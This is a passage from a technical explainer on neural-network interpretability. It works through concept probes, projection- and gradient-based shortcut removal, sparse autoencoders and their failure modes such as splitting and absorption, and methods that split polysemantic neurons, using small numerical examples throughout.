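This time the classifier finds the wrong direction. Projecting an image onto u gives c + 0.5d, so pneumonia adds half as much to the result as a marker does. To predict c exactly, the weights w must satisfy w·u = 1 and w·v = 0. This makes w proportional to u − 0.5v, which is 30 degrees away from u (a cosine of 0.87). Pahde and colleagues prove a similar result for random noise that varies mostly along one slanted line. The best classifier tilts away from that line to reduce the noise in its output.

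This tilt can also make TCAV scores misleading. A linear score that depends only on pneumonia must have a gradient orthogonal to u, such as v − 0.5u. Its directional derivative along u − 0.5v is −0.375 for every image. The TCAV score is therefore 0, which would normally mean that the marker lowers the network's score, but here the marker has no effect on it. The derivative along the Pattern-CAV is correctly zero.

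If the concepts are correlated and their directions also overlap, the Pattern-CAV is still u + 0.6v and the noise-free classifier is still proportional to u − 0.5v. The pattern's error comes only from the correlation, and the noise-free classifier's error comes only from the overlap. Real probes have noise and penalties, so correlation and overlap both affect them.

### Rotating the neurons

None of these calculations used the neurons' axes, apart from placing u and v along them at the start. The rotation test used on the discovery methods shows why. If an orthogonal matrix R turns each activation vector a into Rᵀa, applying the same rotation to the probe's weights gives

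(Rᵀw)·(Rᵀa) = wᵀRRᵀa = w·a and |Rᵀw| = |w|.

Rotating the data leaves every term in the ridge objective unchanged, so the best probe changes from w to Rᵀw and makes the same predictions. The gradient of the network's score also becomes Rᵀ∇f, so the directional derivatives and the TCAV score stay the same. The Pattern-CAV rotates in the same way because the two means rotate with the data.

The argument covers logistic classifiers and support vector machines that penalise the squared length of w. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) proves it for logistic regression without a penalty, if training starts from zero weights and takes vanishingly small steps. Some ways of preparing the activations make the fitted direction depend on the neuron axes, such as rescaling each neuron separately or representing each channel by its maximum over the image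 instead of its average. Delzer and Bender choose between the maximum and the average by tuning.

Whether neurons are monosemantic or polysemantic therefore makes no difference to a ridge probe. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) starts from the fact that a rotation invariant method has the same error on every rotated version of a problem. Such a method must learn a concept equally fast whether the concept has its own neuron or is spread over hundreds.

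Sparse probes can take advantage of clear neurons. An *L1* probe penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, and a *k-sparse* probe may use at most k neurons. Both depend on the choice of axes. The weight vector (1, 0) has an absolute sum of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which has an absolute sum of about 1.41 and uses two neurons instead of one.

In the correlated X-ray example, suppose an L1 probe minimises half the average squared error plus 0.1(|w₁| + |w₂|). If the marker and pneumonia each have their own neuron, the result is w = (0.6, 0), which is purely the marker's direction. The pneumonia neuron gets no weight at any strength of this penalty, but always gets some under a ridge penalty. If the concept directions are rotated by 45 degrees, so that u is (0.71, 0.71) and v is (−0.71, 0.71), the same probe uses only the second neuron, which responds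 equally to the marker and pneumonia.

A probe restricted to one neuron detects the marker perfectly before the rotation. Afterwards its accuracy is 90%, because images with only the marker and images with only pneumonia give the same reading. A ridge probe with a small penalty detects the marker perfectly both before and after the rotation.

### Removing a direction by projection

Model correction puts more weight on the direction than probing does, since it changes the network along it. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, introduced a method called P-ClArC (projective class artifact compensation). They fit a CAV w of length one to the artefact and insert a step after the layer that replaces each activation vector a with

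a′ = a − (w·a)w + (w·z)w,

where z is the mean activation vector of images without the artefact. Every image then has the same reading along w, one typical of clean images, and nothing orthogonal to w changes. The network needs no retraining, and if the next layer is linear, the step amounts to deleting the part of its weights that lies along w.

Anders and colleagues acknowledge the "strong assumption" that all other concepts lie in directions orthogonal to w. In the correlated X-ray example the concepts themselves meet this condition, since u and v are orthogonal. The fitted direction u + 0.6v does not. Leaving aside the constant term, which is the same for every image, removing it changes the two concepts' directions as follows:

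u → 0.26u − 0.44v

v → 0.74v − 0.44u.

The correction leaves 26% of the marker's unwanted reading along u and removes 26% of pneumonia's useful reading along v. The percentages are the same for squared length. The marker also now lowers the reading along v by 0.44, which it did not do before the correction.

The damage to the output depends on how later layers use the two directions. Suppose the network's score is c + d and it diagnoses pneumonia above 0.5. It is wrong about the 10% of images that have the marker but no pneumonia. Removing u would turn the score into d, which is always right. Removing u + 0.6v turns it into

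0.29d − 0.18c + 0.14.

This score never exceeds 0.44, so the corrected network would classify every patient as healthy. The score falls so far because the network used the sum of the two directions, and u + 0.6v lies close to that sum.

A check on the original images could easily miss the remaining trace of the marker. After the projection, everything that still varies between images is a multiple of d − 0.6c, so printing a marker on a given X-ray still lowers this quantity by 0.6. But its average is 0.2 both with the marker (0.8 − 0.6) and without it. The averages match only because pneumonia is more common among the original images with the marker, which offsets the drop of 0.6.

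### Penalising the gradient

Projection also treats every class alike, although a shortcut for one class may be evidence for another. Dreyer and colleagues taught a network to associate timestamps with the tench, a fish, but the same network has a "digital clock" class for which displayed numbers are relevant. Their method, RR-ClArC ("right reason" ClArC), retrains the network with an extra term in its loss:

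L = classification loss + λ(∇[m·f(a)]·w)²,

where f(a) is the list of class scores and m is a list of weights, one per class. The term is zero when a small step along the CAV leaves the weighted sum of scores unchanged.

To correct only the tench class, the researchers set m to 1 for tench and 0 for all other classes. To correct all classes, they draw each entry of m at random from +1 and −1 for every image, which worked better than setting all entries to 1. With all ones, a rise in one class score can cancel a fall in another. They freeze the layers up to the one where they fitted the CAV, because retraining those layers could move the artefact to a different direction.

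RR-ClArC and P-ClArC aim at the same condition, that the output shouldn't change along w. If the score in the X-ray example is linear and the penalty is very strong, it has to take the form

α(d − 0.6c) + b,

which uses the same quantity that survived the projection. The difference is that retraining can choose α and b. If it minimises squared error in predicting pneumonia on the original images, it arrives at α = 1 and b = 0.3.

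The diagnoses are then correct again with a threshold of 0.5, but the marker still affects the score, now as evidence against pneumonia. A patient with pneumonia scores 1.3 without the marker and 0.7 with it. With some noise, the classifier will miss the disease more often at the hospital that prints markers. The gradient penalty restores the strength of the useful signal, but it can't separate two concepts that the CAV has mixed.

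If the concepts' directions overlap, removing even the correct CAV causes damage. With u·v = 0.5 and no correlation, removing u eliminates the marker but shortens pneumonia's direction to v − 0.5u, which has 75% of its former squared length. Removing the classifier's direction, u − 0.5v, leaves pneumonia intact but turns the marker's direction into 0.5v, so a marker now shifts the representation in the same direction as pneumonia, by half as much. The table compares the four cases by squared length, using the noise-free classifier.

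| Concepts | Direction removed | Marker remaining | Pneumonia lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated, orthogonal | Pattern-CAV, u + 0.6v | 26% | 26% |
| Correlated, orthogonal | Classifier, u | 0% | 0% |
| Independent, overlapping | Pattern-CAV, u | 0% | 25% |
| Independent, overlapping | Classifier, u − 0.5v | 25% | 0% |

### Better examples and orthogonal directions

One remedy for correlation, which Delzer and Bender advise, is to fit the CAV to images of a single class. Among X-rays that all show pneumonia, d is always 1, so the difference between images with and without the marker is exactly u. This works only for concepts that the class label holds constant. If the hospital also uses an older scanner that produces grainier images, graininess will still differ between the two sets, and the CAV will include it.

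Another remedy is to fit the directions of several concepts together and push them towards right angles. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, do this for concepts such as "beard" and "necktie", which often occur together in photographs of celebrities and have similar CAVs. Holstege and colleagues fit one classifier for the unwanted concept and one for the network's task, and require the two classifiers' weights to be orthogonal.

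This works well in the correlated X-ray example. The Pattern-CAVs for the marker and pneumonia are u + 0.6v and 0.6u + v, which have a cosine of 0.88. Turning them apart by equal amounts until they are orthogonal gives exactly u and v. But in the overlapping example, the Pattern-CAVs are already correct and 60 degrees apart, so the same procedure would turn each of them 15 degrees away from its correct direction. Holstege and colleagues argue that in a high-dimensional space, orthogonal directions can still capture most of what predicts each concept. That may be enough for useful predictions, but a correction could still leave part of the unwanted concept behind.

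### What cleaner units could cure

Suppose the units measured the two concepts separately, so that the activations became the list (c, d). The marker and pneumonia would then lie along different axes, whatever the angle between u and v, so overlap would no longer tilt the classifier. Setting the first unit to zero and rebuilding the activations would give dv, which contains none of the marker and all of the pneumonia signal. If u and v are orthogonal, rotating the neurons is enough to find such units. Otherwise, the units have to come from a dictionary whose directions can overlap.

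Cleaner units don't change which concepts occur together in the images, so the Pattern-CAV computed from the list (c, d) is (1, 0.6), just as mixed as before. A ridge probe still moves towards it as the penalty or noise increases. Cleaner units help with this correlation only if someone uses the marker's unit alone, after finding it by inspection or with a sparse probe. That unit must also respond to every marker, since setting it to zero can't remove the markers it misses.

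Correlation between concepts can also affect which units a method finds. In the X-ray example, 40% of images show both the marker and pneumonia, 10% show only the marker and 10% show only pneumonia. With one unit for each concept, an average of 1.0 units are active per image. If a third unit is active instead of those two when both concepts are present, the average falls to 0.6, so a method that favours few active units may learn a unit that stands for the combination.

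## Sparse dictionaries as a source of cleaner units

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary whose directions can overlap. It represents a layer of d neurons with m latents, where m is usually larger than d. The ratio m/d is its *expansion factor*. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so an SAE with 98,304 latents has an expansion factor of 128.

### Encoder, sparse code and decoder

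The *encoder* turns an activation vector x into a list of latent activations,

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

and the *decoder* rebuilds the vector from that list,

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The list f is called the *sparse code* because most of its m entries should be zero for any given input. Each latent has two directions. Its row of W_enc determines which activations it responds to, and its column of W_dec is the direction it adds to the rebuilt vector. The columns of W_dec form the dictionary.

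Training adjusts the weights to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

over many millions of activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on latent activation, and λ sets its strength. As Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, an SAE without a penalty could rebuild its input without separating any concepts. The decoder's columns also need a fixed length, usually one. Otherwise training could halve every latent's activation and double every column, which halves the penalty without changing x̂, and repeat this indefinitely.

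To check faithfulness, researchers replace the activation x with its reconstruction x̂ and measure how well the network still predicts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports this test for eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small. On a scale from 0 (the layer's activations set to zero) to 1 (the original network), the smallest SAE (768 latents, about 35 active at a time) scored 0.915 and the largest (98,304 latents, about 44 active at a time) scored 0.980.

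As with other discovery methods, people name a latent after the inputs that activate it most strongly, or have a language model read these inputs and write the label. For images, a program can choose the label from a list of words by comparing how strongly each image activates the latent with how well each word fits that image. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, warn that this method may label a licence-plate latent "car", because a car usually surrounds the plate. They instead compare activations and words at each position in the image.

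### Three concepts in two neurons

The earlier example of stripes, wheels and fur, with directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, shows how an SAE separates concepts. Let the directions be

stripes (1, 0), wheels (−0.5, 0.87), fur (−0.5, −0.87).

The first neuron's activation changes for all three concepts, and the second neuron's for two of them. An SAE with three latents and no biases can use these directions as both encoder rows and decoder columns. For an image of wheels, the ReLU again removes the negative values for stripes and fur, and the decoder maps the resulting code, (0, 1, 0), exactly back to (−0.5, 0.87). Stripes and fur work the same way, so each latent responds to only one concept, although neither neuron does.

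The penalty makes training favor this solution. The three directions add up to zero, so the code (1, 2, 1) also rebuilds wheels exactly, but its penalty is four times as large. A dictionary made of the neurons' own axes, in both positive and negative directions, could rebuild everything too, but its activations for wheels would be 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37 instead of 1.

The example also shows two faults, one of which is *shrinkage*. If the wheels latent has activation a for an image of wheels, the loss is (1 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best activation is 0.9, although the concept's true strength is 1.

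The other fault appears when concepts occur together. As before, an image with wheels and fur gives only ½ for each, so the decoder rebuilds only half of the activation vector. The exact code is (0, 1, 1), but no choice of encoder weights gives the right code for every pair of concepts. The wheels latent would have to equal 1 for wheels alone, wheels with fur, and wheels with stripes. These three points don't lie on a line, so the only linear function plus a constant that equals 1 at all of them equals 1 everywhere, including at stripes alone, where it should be 0.

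### Other encoders and targets

Several variants address shrinkage. A *TopK* SAE drops the penalty and keeps the k largest latent activations for each input, so nothing pushes the kept values down. But it keeps the same number of activations for every input, whether the image shows a blank wall or a crowded street. *BatchTopK* keeps the B × k largest activations across a batch of B inputs, so a complex input can use more latents than a simple one. After training, it uses a fixed threshold so that an input's code doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

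*JumpReLU* learns a threshold for each latent, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. Suppose a latent reads 0.2 for the wrong concept because two directions overlap. An ordinary ReLU can remove this reading with a bias of −0.2, but the bias also lowers a correct reading of 1 to 0.8. A threshold of 0.2 leaves the correct reading at 1. Leask and colleagues point out that, in practice, reaching a chosen level of sparsity requires a search over penalty strengths, which takes a lot of compute.

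*Matching Pursuit* SAEs, the subject of *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), select latents one at a time. The encoder finds the latent whose direction best matches x, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. For wheels with fur, it might first give wheels an activation of ½. Fur then gets 0.75 from the remainder, and further steps bring both activations towards 1. Because each choice depends on what earlier choices left unexplained, this method suits concepts that form a hierarchy, such as "animal" and "dog".

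A *transcoder* has the same parts as an SAE, but it learns to predict the output of a block of neurons from the block's input, using a sparse code. Its latents therefore describe what the block computes, whereas an SAE's latents describe what an activation vector contains. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work that used transcoders to simplify the analysis of how GPT-2 computes whether one number is greater than another.

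### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary can be more faithful but have less useful units. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that only the reconstruction error ties a sparse autoencoder directly to the network's behaviour. Sparsity is a proxy for clarity, and training can reduce the sparsity penalty in ways that make the latents worse.

In *feature splitting*, several narrow latents replace a general one. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Each new latent may be monosemantic, but none responds to punctuation in general, even though that could be the concept the network uses.

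*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case in which the new latents keep the original's direction and divide its inputs among themselves. If a new latent has a share s of the original's total squared activation, its activation similarity to the original is √s. For example, a comma latent with a 49% share has a similarity of 0.7, and a question-mark latent with a 4% share has a similarity of 0.2. These two latents have the same direction but are never active together, so they look identical when compared by direction and unrelated when compared by activation.

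*Feature absorption* occurs when a general latent fails to activate on some inputs that fit its concept. Suppose w₁ is the direction for female words and w₂ is an orthogonal direction for the name "Lily", both of length one. Other female words give the activation w₁, and "Lily" gives w₁ + w₂. With one latent per concept, "Lily" activates both latents at 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If the second latent instead points along (w₁ + w₂)/√2, it can reconstruct "Lily" exactly by itself, with an activation of √2. The penalty falls to about 1.41λ, but the latent for female words no longer activates on "Lily".

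A linear encoder can easily learn this. The row w₁ − w₂ gives 1 for other female words and 0 for "Lily", and the row √2w₂ gives 0 for other female words and √2 for "Lily". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) presents the general result and reports mean absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. These rates are measured against probe directions, so they also depend on whether the probes found the right concepts.

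Bussmann and colleagues found the "Lily" case in a small language model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one responded to "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent.

Their remedy, the *Matryoshka* SAE, trains nested dictionaries. The first m₁ latents must reconstruct the input on their own, so must the first m₂, and so on, and training minimises the sum of their reconstruction errors. Suppose the smallest dictionary in the "Lily" example has only the general latent. The squared error for "Lily" is then 1 if this latent is active and 2 if it is inactive. With λ = 0.2, absorption lowers the penalty by about 0.12 but raises the reconstruction error by 1.

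In an artificial test with a hierarchy of concepts, Bussmann and colleagues found that the general latents of an ordinary SAE turned off when more specific ones were active, while those of the Matryoshka SAE stayed on. The nested training made reconstruction slightly worse across their experiments. *C²R* (2026) also addresses splitting and absorption, but does so by penalizing the spread of one concept over redundant latents.

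### Composition and the choice of dictionary size

The penalty can also merge unrelated concepts. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, and use only one for the same square. This can happen even when colour and shape are uncorrelated, unlike in the X-ray example, where pneumonia and the marker often appeared together.

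If larger dictionaries only divided or combined the same concepts, one size might still give a complete list. To test whether this was all they did, Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a procedure they call *stitching*. They treated a latent as new if its decoder direction had a cosine below 0.7 with that of every latent in the smaller SAE. Adding new latents usually improved the reconstruction. Adding the others usually made it worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already represented, but using them to replace their counterparts in that SAE helped.

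Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 sparse autoencoder (SAE), 657 were new relative to the 768-latent SAE. One of the new latents responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller SAE had therefore left out some information entirely.

The larger dictionaries had a different problem, which was that a single latent could combine several concepts. Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE* on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a network's activations. It represented 49,152 directions with 2,304 meta-latents, using four per direction on average. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with "E". Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents,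 a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so meta-latents often miss part of what a latent represents. It could also be useful for a network to represent Einstein separately from scientists in general. The experiments show that dictionary size changes the units, but they don't identify which units the network uses.

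### Different seeds, different latents

Even at a fixed size, the dictionary depends on the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on a small language model, using three seeds for each value of k. They counted a latent as stable if both other dictionaries had a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. After a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 64% of latents were stable with k = 64 and 56% with k = 128, but only 3% with k = 256. With k = 256, most latents were almost never active.

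Stable latents and their matches usually had similar activations too, with a median correlation of 0.90. Stable latents also tended to have close neighbours in their own dictionary, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated directions to be easier for every run to find.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) designed the *Archetypal SAE* to make dictionaries more stable. It requires each decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, or close to one. They reported much better agreement between runs than with ordinary SAEs, but their runs all started from the same dictionary, obtained by k-means clustering.

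In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) tested the effects of the archetypal constraint and the shared start separately. On the image network DINOv2, the average cosine distance between matched directions was 0.433 for ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts and 0.243 for archetypal SAEs with a shared start. Ordinary SAEs with the same shared start had the lowest distance, 0.068. On a language model, when both kinds started randomly, the archetypal SAEs converged more slowly. The stability therefore seems to come from the shared start rather than the constraint, although the tests covered only one image class, one language-model layer and one set of training choices.

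A constraint on the encoder may work better. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) require each latent's encoder row and decoder column to have a dot product of 1. This constraint improved agreement between seeds and nearly eliminated *dead* latents, which never activate. It doesn't rule out absorption, though. Both absorbing latents in the "Lily" example already satisfy it, since (w₁ − w₂)·w₁ = 1 and √2w₂·(w₁ + w₂)/√2 = 1.

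### Replacing the encoder with sparse coding

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the instability to the encoder's errors. Training updates the dictionary using the encoder's codes, so bad codes can lead to bad directions. The paper's method, *ConSDL* (consistent sparse dictionary learning), has no trained encoder. For each input, it searches for the non-negative code that minimises the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, given the current dictionary.

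In the example of wheels with fur, the best code at λ = 0.2 is (0, 0.8, 0.8), which activates the right latents, but too weakly. ConSDL then recalculates the strengths of the active latents without the penalty, which gives (0, 1, 1). Next, it updates the dictionary, adding a penalty on pairs of latents that are active together and point in very similar directions.

Choi and colleagues first tested ConSDL and ordinary SAEs on artificial activations with known directions, in 16 settings that varied the number of concepts and how unequal their frequencies were. ConSDL recovered nearly all the directions and strengths in every setting, while ordinary SAEs failed in the harder ones. When the researchers kept a trained ReLU SAE's dictionary and recalculated only the codes, the correlation with the true strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98 with about 3,000 concepts, but only from 0.16 to 0.17 with about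 12,000, because the SAE had learned the wrong directions.

On two image networks and two language models, ConSDL's matched directions had an average cosine of 0.84 between seeds, and their activations had a correlation of 0.78. These figures were 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six kinds of SAE, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best SAE on each measure.

The additional steps were essential on the language model Pythia-160M. With sparse coding alone, 9,767 of 12,288 latents were dead and the average cosine between seeds was 0.29. Recalculating the strengths raised the cosine to 0.84 but left 3,191 near-duplicates. The similarity penalty removed the duplicates and lowered the cosine slightly, to 0.81.

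Consistency doesn't necessarily make concepts easier to detect. For the image network CLIP, the best single ConSDL latent detected image classes slightly better than the best latent from any SAE (0.52 against 0.49). But with five latents on DINOv2, the best SAE scored higher than ConSDL (0.54 against 0.50). Consistency also doesn't prevent splitting. A ReLU SAE had one latent for beer bottles, while ConSDL had five, for features such as bottle necks and bubbles. ConSDL also takes more computation than an SAE, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on fairly small networks.

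### Concepts with curved shapes

Dictionaries may sometimes disagree because a concept doesn't have a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts such as days, years, colours and temperatures, whose values form curves or surfaces, called *manifolds*, in activation space. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, moving activations gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" changed the output probabilities smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

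An SAE can represent such a shape in two ways. A small, fixed group of latents can span the space that contains the shape, with their activations serving as coordinates. Or separate latents can each cover part of the shape, such as one day of the week, which the researchers call *tiling*. Because a curve can be divided in many ways, two SAEs could represent it equally well without sharing any latents.

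Bhalla and colleagues first mixed 48 artificial shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space. Small groups of latents captured the shapes best when about four latents were active per input, and did worse with fewer or more. They then trained five kinds of SAE on Llama, including TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. For each concept, they added latents one at a time and measured how much of the concept's shape the latents could reconstruct. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupied. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

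A person who inspects one of these latents sees only a fragment of the concept. Comparing when latents were active was a better way to find which ones belonged together than comparing their decoder directions, which didn't reveal the groups. The researchers fitted a statistical model of which latents tend to be active together or exclude one another, after allowing for how often each is active. The model recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

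### Latents that switch off in context

A latent can also stop responding to a concept when other details are added. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether "yellow shovel" activates the latents for "shovel" as well as those for "yellow". They wrote 200 sequences, each of which began with a sentence such as "This is a shovel" and added adjectives one at a time, up to five. They then compared which latents were active at the noun.

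Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents active for the plain noun switched off, and more did so as the number of adjectives grew. The pattern was similar across several kinds of SAE and models with 270 million to 27 billion weights. Matryoshka SAEs behaved much like the others, which suggests that absorption isn't the main cause. A TopK SAE would lose some old latents anyway, because only k can be active at once and new ones must replace old ones.

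The missing information may still be somewhere in the network. In the middle layers of the smallest model, roughly 60% of the lost latents had been active in the same SAE at an earlier layer. The switching also need not be an SAE error, because the model could represent a yellow shovel in a way that isn't simply "yellow" plus "shovel". But anyone who treats the active latents as a list of what the input contains would wrongly conclude that much of the shovel had disappeared.

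### Consequences for lists, probes and corrections

For example, suppose someone trains an SAE on the skin-lesion classifier and looks for latents that respond to the coloured patches.

| Problem | Discovered concept list | Probe on one latent | Switching off one latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting: one latent per patch colour | Has no general entry for patches | Misses the other colours | Other colours still mislead the classifier |
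| Absorption: the patch latent is silent for orange | Entry looks general but has a hidden exception | Misses orange patches | Orange patches keep their effect |
| Composition: one latent for "patch on pale skin" | Joins two concepts in one entry | Misses patches on darker skin | May also remove information about skin tone |
| Seed instability | Changes when someone retrains the SAE | Chosen latent may have no counterpart | The correction may not carry over to a new SAE |
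| Curved concept: patch hue | Spreads one property over many entries | Detects only part of the range | May produce an activation that no real image has |
| Context: the latent switches off beside a ruler | Omits a patch that is visible | Misses patches beside rulers | Has no effect on those images |

Using several latents helps with some of these problems. A probe can combine the latents for orange, green and blue patches, and a correction can switch off all three. Absorption is harder to correct this way. Suppose the network has one direction for blue colour, which the classifier should ignore, and another for a bluish pigment, which is medical evidence and never occurs without blue. After absorption, one latent represents blue without pigment and another represents the two together. Switching off only the first latent leaves the blue signal in every image with pigment, but switching off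 both also removes the pigment signal.

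## Splitting neurons and training networks with cleaner units

A sparse autoencoder replaces a layer's neurons with a new dictionary of features, and it rarely reconstructs the layer's activations exactly. Some other methods keep the neurons and separate the meanings of each one, while others train networks whose units are clearer from the start.

### Grouping the images that activate a neuron

O'Mahony and colleagues start with the 100 images that activate a neuron most strongly. They record the whole layer's activations for each image (2,048 averaged channels in the classifier Inception V3) and group images whose activation vectors lie close together. To set the number of groups, they first merge groups until the next merger would exceed a chosen distance. They then use k-means to form that number of groups, and discard outliers and any group with fewer than five images. The average activation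 vector of each remaining group, scaled to length one, becomes a concept vector.

This method separated apples from sports in neuron 35. Three of the neuron's top images showed net-like patterns, but the method discarded that group because it was too small, so it can miss rare meanings. The number of concepts also depends on the distance threshold. For neuron 1, which responds to underwater scenes, the method returns either one concept or two (scuba divers and general underwater scenes).

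One weakness is that the average includes whatever the group shares with all other images. Suppose every image activates two neurons at 3, apples add 1 to the first neuron, and sports add 1 to the second. The group averages are (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a cosine of 0.96, although apples and sports change the activations in perpendicular directions. The Pattern-CAV avoids this by subtracting the average activations of images without the concept.

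Another weakness is that a layer's activations reflect everything in an image, including things unrelated to the neuron. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of its top images also contain aeroplanes or boats, which make the activation vectors less alike than they should be.

### Grouping by what drove the neuron

PURE therefore compares images by which units in the previous layer caused the neuron to activate. For neuron k and earlier unit i, it computes

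Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ,

where A is an activation. If the neuron takes a weighted sum of the earlier units and applies a ReLU, Rᵢ is simply the weight times the earlier activation whenever the neuron is active. K-means then groups the lists of R values for the top 100 images, and each group becomes a "virtual" neuron. For a new image, the method computes the same list and assigns the neuron's activation to the nearest group.

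The virtual neurons only label the network's activations and don't change the network. Each activation gets one label, so if a neuron responds to hairy dogs and mazes, a picture with both counts as only one of them.

Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on the second-to-last layer of three ResNet classifiers. They cropped each image to the part that activated the neuron, then used CLIP's activations to measure how visually similar the crops were, as a substitute for human judgement. PURE's groups were more distinct than groups based on the layer's activations, and nearly as distinct as groups made by running the crops through DINOv2. The researchers recommended tests with people and left open whether purer units would improve concept discovery, probing or model correction.

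The score proposed in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) can help identify which neurons need splitting. It rates each channel by how well its top image patches cluster, how closely the clusters match class labels, and how clearly each cluster fits a single description. Scores were higher in a later stage of a ResNet-50 than in an earlier one. However, the clustering part of the score is flawed because it compares the patches with randomly rotated copies. Rotation preserves all distances, so the copies cluster equally well, apart from chance differences between runs.

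### Rewiring a channel with class labels

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, give each meaning of a polysemantic channel its own channel. They look for a channel that matters to two classes and, for each class, average how much every earlier channel contributes to that channel. If the two lists of averages have a cosine similarity below 0.5, they treat the channel as polysemantic. For example, channel 1660 of a ResNet-50 matters to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", and its two lists have a cosine similarity of 0.47.

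Let W₁ be the channel's incoming weights from earlier channels that matter mainly for clocks, W₂ those that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and W₀ the rest. The method replaces the channel with three new ones, whose incoming weights are W₁ + W₀, W₂ + W₀ and W₀. It then adds the first two and subtracts the third:

(W₁ + W₀) + (W₂ + W₀) − W₀ = W₁ + W₂ + W₀.

This recovers the original channel exactly, so the network's outputs stay the same. Across the channels that Hesse and colleagues split, the first new channel had on average 114% of the original's activation for images of its own class and −9% for images of the other class. The second had 125% for its own class and −21% for the other. The third stayed close to zero, so it probably doesn't need explaining.

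Since these are real channels, standard tools such as feature visualisation work on them directly. But the method needs class labels and separates only two concepts at a time. It also can't separate concepts that occur in the same class, such as a ruler and a coloured patch that both appear in images of benign lesions.

### DUNE, step by step

DUNE also rewires the network, but finds the concepts by clustering instead of using labels. Bağcı and colleagues apply it to one neuron at a time.

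The first step collects the positions in images where the neuron is most active. Their main experiment used up to 400,000 positions per neuron, so it covered much more than the few strongest examples. For each position, DUNE then computes a *contribution vector*,

cⱼ = Wⱼqⱼ,

where qⱼ is the activation of earlier unit j and Wⱼ is the weight that connects it to the neuron. It scales each vector to length one, so that only the pattern of contributions matters.

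Next, DUNE clusters these vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups without needing their number in advance and leaves ambiguous points out. If there is only one group, DUNE leaves the neuron unchanged. Otherwise, it averages the vectors in each group, giving more weight to those that clearly belong, and scales the average to length one.

Each group then gets a *subunit* with its own share of the neuron's incoming weights. With two groups, DUNE compares the sizes of their average contributions from each earlier unit. If the larger size times a margin ρ exceeds the smaller one, the larger group's subunit gets the whole weight. Otherwise, the two subunits get half each. With more groups, several subunits can share a weight that the others don't get. DUNE tries 20 values of ρ between 0.05 and 1 for each neuron and keeps the one that best separates the subunits' activations.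 It then adds the subunits together and passes the sum to the rest of the network.

For example, suppose a neuron responds to cats and cars. It reads three earlier units, for fur, wheels and brightness, with weights (2, 2, 3) and a bias of −1. The earlier activations are (2, 0, 1) for a bright picture of a cat and (0, 2, 1) for a bright picture of a car. The contribution vectors are then

cat: (4, 0, 3), scaled to (0.8, 0, 0.6)

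car: (0, 4, 3), scaled to (0, 0.8, 0.6).

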